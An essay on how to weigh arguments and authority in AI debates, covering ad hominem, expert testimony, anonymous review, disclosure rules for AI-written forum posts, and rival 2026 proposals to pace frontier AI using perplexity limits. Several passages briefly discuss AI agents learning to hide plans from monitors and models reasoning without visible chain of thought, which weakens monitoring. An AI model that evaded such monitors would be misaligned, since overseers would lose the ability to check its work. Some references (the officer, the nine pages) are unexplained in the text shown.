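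*11 ways to be less deferential*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, gives a partly joking answer to Dai's question about why people don't simply defer less. The post grew out of a conversation with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its central advice is to accept being ignorant and have views anyway. AI news comes too fast for a slow reader to keep up, and if everyone who felt ignorant stayed silent, only those who didn't notice or care about their ignorance would talk. Stating a guess and letting others correct it is also often quicker than reading everything first. Another suggestion is to start with broad questions, such as whether people should be stopping AI, because they need less technical knowledge and few people examine them. Others are to respect people who ask silly-sounding questions, to refuse to "understand" anything that isn't clear, and to say when one is only passing on information.

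This is hard to reconcile with the moderators' request that newcomers deal with existing arguments first. It makes more sense for comments and questions than for long posts, because a wrong guess in a comment takes up only a few seconds of readers' time. An uninformed view also adds evidence only if it is independent and better than chance. The post's riskiest suggestion is to assume that people who don't seem to be making sense aren't. That may help a researcher who is too easily impressed, but a layperson who always did it would dismiss every expert they couldn't follow. The post acknowledges that people who know cranks worry about others being too dismissive, not too easily impressed.

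### When a remark about a person is evidence

Dai's list and Ben Garfinkel's post on Yudkowsky's predictions both criticized a person. Forum users often reject such criticism as ad hominem, meaning that it attacks the speaker instead of what the speaker said. An ad hominem argument is a fallacy when the personal fact has no bearing on the conclusion. But TsviBT's readers were discussing how far to rely on Yudkowsky's judgement, so his past judgements were relevant.

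The simplest test is to ask what the reader is taking on trust. Suppose someone writes that the stranger has never worked at an AI company. In step 1 of the nine pages, the stranger asserts that companies will keep training their agents until the monitor raises few alarms. The officer has only the stranger's word for this, so the remark is relevant evidence. But it would be a fallacy to use the remark against the claim that such training rewards hiding a plan as much as having none, because the officer can follow that reasoning himself.

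The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that an appeal to expert opinion is a reasonable but provisional argument, which stands until someone asks a suitable question that the person making it can't answer. *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) lists six such questions. The right-hand column below has invented remarks about the researcher's endorsement, each of which would be relevant if true.

| Walton's question, in brief | A relevant remark |
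|---|---|
| How credible is she as an expert? | She has done no research for ten years. |
| Is she an expert in the field the claim belongs to? | She studies how models learn and has never tried to defeat a monitor. |
| What did she say that implies the claim? | She called the monitor the most promising safeguard she has seen, and the most promising one may still fail. |
| Is she personally reliable as a source? | She advises the company that sells it. |
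| Do other experts agree? | Two people who have tested monitors doubt that it works. |
| What evidence does she base it on? | She endorsed it before anyone had run a trial. |

A remark that answers none of the six questions, such as that someone is arrogant or has odd friends, can be left out. The fourth question, whether a person is honest, needs the most care. It is easy to ask and merely asking does damage, so whoever raises it should bring some evidence. It also helps to say how much a fact about someone should affect the weight given to their views. Others can discuss the claim "She advises the company, so I'd count her praise for less," but "she advises the company" on its own is often only a hint that they should ignore her.

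People skip the third question more often than they should. Later in the thread under TsviBT's essay, a commenter nominated Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as a better strategist than Yudkowsky. Oliver Habryka looked Gill up on Wikipedia, found a sentence about AI helping to achieve the UN's development goals, and concluded that Gill was deeply confused about AGI, though he acknowledged that the quotation might have had more context. The commenter replied with a list of posts and committees Gill had worked on. Neither the sentence nor the list showed what Gill thinks about AGI, which the others needed to know.

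### Reading without names

An experiment in academic publishing suggests how strongly a name can affect expert readers. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. The reviewers had agreed to take part before they saw any name, so the difference can't come from Smith attracting a friendlier group.

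Suppose a journal asks two reviewers to decide independently and rejects any paper that either of them rejects. At these rates, the paper avoids rejection 59% of the time under Smith's name, 27% without a name, and 12% under Inoua's.

Some of the gap could be reasonable. A reviewer can't check everything, and a laureate's paper may be less likely to contain a hidden mistake. But the reviewers had the training to judge most of the paper for themselves, so the name should have had little effect on their judgment. The experiment used one paper in one field, and few authors are as famous as Smith, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for an ordinary well-known researcher or for a forum post.

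If a forum hid its writers' names, readers would give a stranger's post the same reading as a famous person's. But they couldn't tell whether the writer sells AI monitoring tools, has tested any, or has a record of being right, all of which matter for claims they can't check. They also couldn't use names to choose what to read, and nobody has time to read everything. Hiding names often fails anyway, because regular readers recognise a writer's style and favourite topics. A lasting pseudonym is a partial solution because it hides a writer's job and prizes but still lets readers follow the writer's record and ask questions. However, a pseudonym can also become famous.

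An individual reader can get most of the benefit by having someone else remove the author's name first. The score also needs to be removed, because earlier voters saw the name.

### Posts that AI models write

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), TsviBT argues that people shouldn't publish the output of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, as if they had written it. TsviBT holds that authorship matters even when two texts are identical, because readers care about the thinking that produced the words. People who assert something imply that they believe it for good reasons and will answer questions about it. They also stake some of their reputation on it, since readers remember who turned out to be right.

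Readers can also trace claims to their sources when the people making them answer questions. TsviBT imagines that David wants to exclude Alice from a group because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only Eve's word, which he can find out by asking them. If a model had written Carol's accusation, she might not be able to say where it came from.

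TsviBT argues against posting text written by a model. If the text contains surprising claims that the person posting it hasn't checked, they don't know enough to publish it. If they have checked the claims thoroughly, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second argument is the weakest, since someone may understand a subject well and write English badly. TsviBT's complaints about vague wording also describe the models of 2025, and better models would fix some of these problems. The point about accountability doesn't depend on the quality of the prose, but it applies least to text that readers can verify completely. For example, readers don't need anyone to vouch for a mathematical proof if a program has checked it and the statement it checked is the one they care about.

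LessWrong's moderators cited this essay when they changed their rules in early 2026. One of them gave a simpler reason that doesn't depend on whether models have minds, which is that the named author didn't produce the words. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't confident of it. This can happen even when a model only edits, because models add qualifications and replace words in ways that change the meaning.

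Under the new rules, writers must put a model's text in a marked block that names the model. The requirement also covers model-written text that a person revised and human-written text that a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing, code, or facts and arguments that a writer found with a model's help and put in their own words. Software automatically rejects posts with too much unmarked AI text.

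Neel Nanda, a well-known AI safety researcher, said he dictates his posts, has a model tidy them in his style and edits the result. He objected that readers might skip anything in a marked block, though he stood by every word. The moderators told him his posts were fine but declined to let writers decide for themselves whether their posts were acceptable. Habryka said he had been surprised by how badly people, including some with high karma, judge whether they stand behind such text.

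The EA Forum first relied on writers to be honest about using AI. In May 2026, Tremlett and Francis published a rule in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026) that writers should disclose their AI use at the top of a post. By 3 July the moderators had replaced it. Some people had disclosed uses that didn't need it, while others had posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The forum now scans every post with Pangram, an AI-detection program, and labels it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text escape a label, and writers can dispute the result. Comments aren't labelled, though the moderators would like people to disclose AI use there too.

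One user objected that these rules focus on the wrong thing, because a writer who rewords a model's mistaken research gets no label, while one who checks every claim in a model's draft does. Another answered that the quality of the ideas was only half of what mattered to him, and that he had a right to know whether he was talking to a person. Both have a point, because the label addresses only the second concern. Whether or not the nine pages are labelled as AI-written, the officer should ask the stranger which of the cited experiments he or she has read, and what they found.

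## A worked case: rival proposals for pacing AI development

In November and December 2026, leading figures in AI publicly disagreed about whether and how to slow its development. They were famous, most had a financial or political stake in the outcome, and much of their evidence came from inside AI companies. To weigh their views, it helps to start with what each proposed.

### What each side wants

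Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants Congress to pass a law based on five principles he sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the most advanced AI in general. Under the speed limit, a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and companies can build it safely. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the wait.

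In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier.

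Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offers to collaborate on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures. But he argues that perplexity, as the basis for a limit, would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards a riskier kind of training.

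David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*). In September, Sacks had also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and describe resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

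These proposals are partly compatible. A government could require outside testing, encourage the companies to agree on limits, and spend more on resilience. The disputes are over whether the limits should be law, what they should measure, and whether limiting models is the best use of political effort.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token of a test text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is 1 divided by the nth root of the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that did come next.

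Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is

∛64 = 4.

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of ∛8, or 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

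On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7, and Pachocki's range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

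In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer pace, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. But the test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little text to test on.

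Andrew O'Shei, a little-known blogger, raised an objection to perplexity that requires only arithmetic. He published it the day after Pachocki's post and 11 days before Kaplan replied. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) points out that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. For example, two models might predict a sentence equally well, each giving it an overall probability of 1/64. If one divides the sentence into three tokens, its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If the other divides it into six, its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2.

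One remedy is to take the root by the number of characters. If the sentence has 12 characters, both models then score about 1.41. The companies would also need to use the same test text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. O'Shei's argument therefore rules out a limit on raw scores, but not necessarily a limit on scores that everyone calculates the same way.

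### What perplexity misses

Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does this. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and earns rewards for doing them well. Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains in the second stage.

OpenAI's own GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

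Anthropic calculated these scores, and it competes with OpenAI, so evidence from others is useful. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, had already made a similar point about computing power. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of the computing power used to train a model, but companies have since gained much more from later stages. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested the objection on models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Supporters of a cap could reply that halving the speed would still be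 a large effect.

Perplexity also carries some information about safety. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models built on a base with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. That would weaken any monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, including the one the foundation is considering. O’Shei wrote that a model's score on a test text doesn't correlate cleanly with real-world risk, and this evidence counts against that claim. A reader can therefore accept O’Shei's point about tokens and still doubt the rest of the post.

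Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These cover more of what matters but may be harder to apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

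Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They set three requirements for a workable definition of that use: limiting it should slow progress, companies should not be able to evade the limit by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts. By similar standards, perplexity has the advantage that experts could agree on the number once they had fixed the text and the method. Kaplan's measures might do better on the first requirement but leave more room for argument about the score.

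### Sorting the claims

The table separates claims by who could check them. For the first two, nobody's word matters, because readers can see the answer for themselves.

| Who can check it | Claim | Whose word matters, and their interest | What would make it checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The size of the tokens changes perplexity | Nobody's | The sum with three and six tokens |
| Anyone | OpenAI's two principles contain no figures | Nobody's | Reading them |
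| People with technical skill | Models with equal perplexity can differ widely in ability | Researchers who measure both; Anthropic competes with OpenAI | Repeating Ivanov's test and extending it to closed models |
| People with technical skill | Companies could worsen their score without weakening the model | People who train models; many work for companies that the limit would bind | A public contest to do it with an open model |
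| People with technical skill | A low legal threshold would burden small developers | Economists and small developers; the developers want to avoid the cost | A count of the developers affected and an estimate of their costs |
| People with technical skill | Resilience would reduce harm more than limits on models | Researchers who study how institutions respond to AI; their reputations depend on their earlier views | Dated forecasts, and trials of particular defences |
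| Insiders | OpenAI's perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 | OpenAI; the figures make it look both open and successful | An outside evaluator running every model on the same text |
| Insiders | Most of this year's Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training | Anthropic; the figure makes it look efficient | An auditor reading the training records |
| Insiders | Flawed reinforcement learning contributed to recent incidents | Anthropic; the claim supports its case against a limit on perplexity alone | Incident reports that outsiders have verified |
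| Insiders | Amodei wants the law in order to hold back rivals | Amodei and his colleagues; they would deny it whether or not it was true | Internal documents |

OpenAI's two principles are "evolving limits" and sufficient safeguards beyond each threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls them a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Their lack of figures supports that complaint, but OpenAI presents them as a starting point for an agreement, and the companies could still negotiate figures.

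Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the insiders' claims. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify these figures. But evaluators who need a company's permission to see its records have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Amodei's proposed law would weaken that reason if it stopped companies from withdrawing access.

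### What the charge of self-interest changes

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that its score got worse while the model stayed just as capable. A legislator who can't judge this has to rely partly on Kaplan's word. If she started at even odds and gave a neutral expert's word a likelihood ratio of 4, she would become 80% confident that the claim was true. But Kaplan, as a rival of OpenAI, might well make the claim even if it were false, so she might give Kaplan's word a ratio of only 1.5, which would make her 60% confident.

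The charge of self-interest matters for Kaplan's testimony but not for O'Shei's argument. The sixth root of 64 would still be 2 even if O'Shei had a large stake in Anthropic. A hidden motive would be a reason to check the argument for omissions, such as the remedy of counting characters, and then to judge it with any omissions filled in. Ivanov's test is an intermediate case. Someone who can repeat it doesn't need to trust Ivanov, but the legislator has to trust either Ivanov or whoever repeats it.

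Sacks's charge also combines different kinds of claims, and the one about motives is almost impossible to check from outside. The same is true of his suggestion in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which led to new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Without documents or witnesses, neither claim should change a reader's mind much.

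Sacks's claim about the effects of regulation is easier to examine. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection to safety rules that would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. He says the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models and that the rules would burden smaller developers, to the advantage of rich companies. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since said that most of the Claude models it released this year took fewer than 10²⁶. If so, the threshold is less than ten times below those models, and one set at 10²⁷ would not cover them. But Sacks could still be right about the burden, which depends on how many small developers exceed 10²⁵ and what the rules would cost them.

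Whether Amodei is sincere or hopes to profit from the law, there is reason to change it if it would entrench the largest companies, and it may be worth passing if it would prevent disasters at a reasonable cost. Sacks also has interests, as an investor and as a political ally of a president whose administration he has served, but they don't refute his argument about costs.

A company's conduct can help a reader judge its sincerity, though less than one might expect. In September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Although the timing looks hypocritical, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down might still refuse to do so alone,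 a pressure that the "Pacing the Frontier" letter also describes. An insincere company would have released the model too, so the release barely helps a reader tell a sincere company from an insincere one. The same reasoning partly answers Sacks's question about permission. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that a company can do something alone, but not that it could sustain a 90-day wait while its rivals didn't wait.

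Disclosures that could hurt the speaker deserve more weight, like other statements against interest. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that publishing the figures tells competitors where OpenAI stands. But publishing them also promotes OpenAI's rapid progress to investors, so it may hurt the company less than it seems. Kaplan's motives for warning about reinforcement learning are similarly mixed. The warning supports his case against OpenAI's yardstick, but to give it he had to say that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and that flawed ones seem to have contributed to recent incidents.

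### Three readers with the same credence

Suppose a legislator, a researcher and a citizen have followed the whole exchange. Each thinks there is a 40% chance that a limit on perplexity would work, meaning that it would hold back dangerous models and companies would not evade it. They can still reasonably act differently, because a mistake would hurt some of them more than others, and finding out more would take some of them more effort.

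The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing now. The numbers below are invented, and each person's points are on a separate scale.

The legislator is deciding whether to vote for a law that limits perplexity. She values the law at 100 points if the limit works and −60 if it doesn't, because a bad law would give false comfort and take years to repeal. Voting against it is worth 0. If she votes for it now, she can expect

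0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 points.

She could instead ask for a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. The chance that the limit works and the study says so is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The chance that it doesn't work but the study says it does is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. If she votes for the law only after a favourable study, she can expect

0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 60 = 24.8 points.

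The study is therefore worth 20.8 points to her. If waiting for it would lose 10 points, she should wait. If she thinks that dangerous models are only months away, as the recent fall in OpenAI's perplexity might suggest, she may estimate that waiting would lose 30 points and vote now. Her credence about perplexity is 40% in both cases, so her vote depends on her view of the timing.

She might also be able to reduce the harm from a mistake. If the law expired after a year unless Congress renewed it, a failed limit might lose only 20 points instead of 60. If the gain stayed the same, voting for the law now would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20, or 28 points, and the study would add only 1.6. Passing the temporary law would then be better than waiting, even if the delay lost only 10 points.

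The researcher is deciding whether to build a tool that measures perplexity the same way at every company. The tool would be worth 10 points if the limit works, and he would lose 2 points' worth of time if it doesn't. Starting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2, or 2.8 points. Waiting for the same study would raise this by 0.16, to 2.96, but he would lose 1 point by sitting idle, so he should start now. A second researcher might reasonably run the study instead, because its result is worth far more to the legislator than to anyone building a tool.

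The citizen is deciding whether to write to her representative in support of outside checks on the figures that AI companies publish. She thinks the checks would be useful whether or not a perplexity limit works, so the study can't change her decision. She can say that she doesn't know whether perplexity is a good yardstick. It may be more useful for her to consider whether the government should have the power to block training, and how long a delay in new medical treatments she would accept for a lower risk of disaster. Experts can estimate the delay and the risk, but she has to decide how much each matters to her. A neighbour who gives the perplexity limit the same 40% chance of working, but fears that officials would misuse the power to block training, could reasonably write to the same representative against Amodei's plan.
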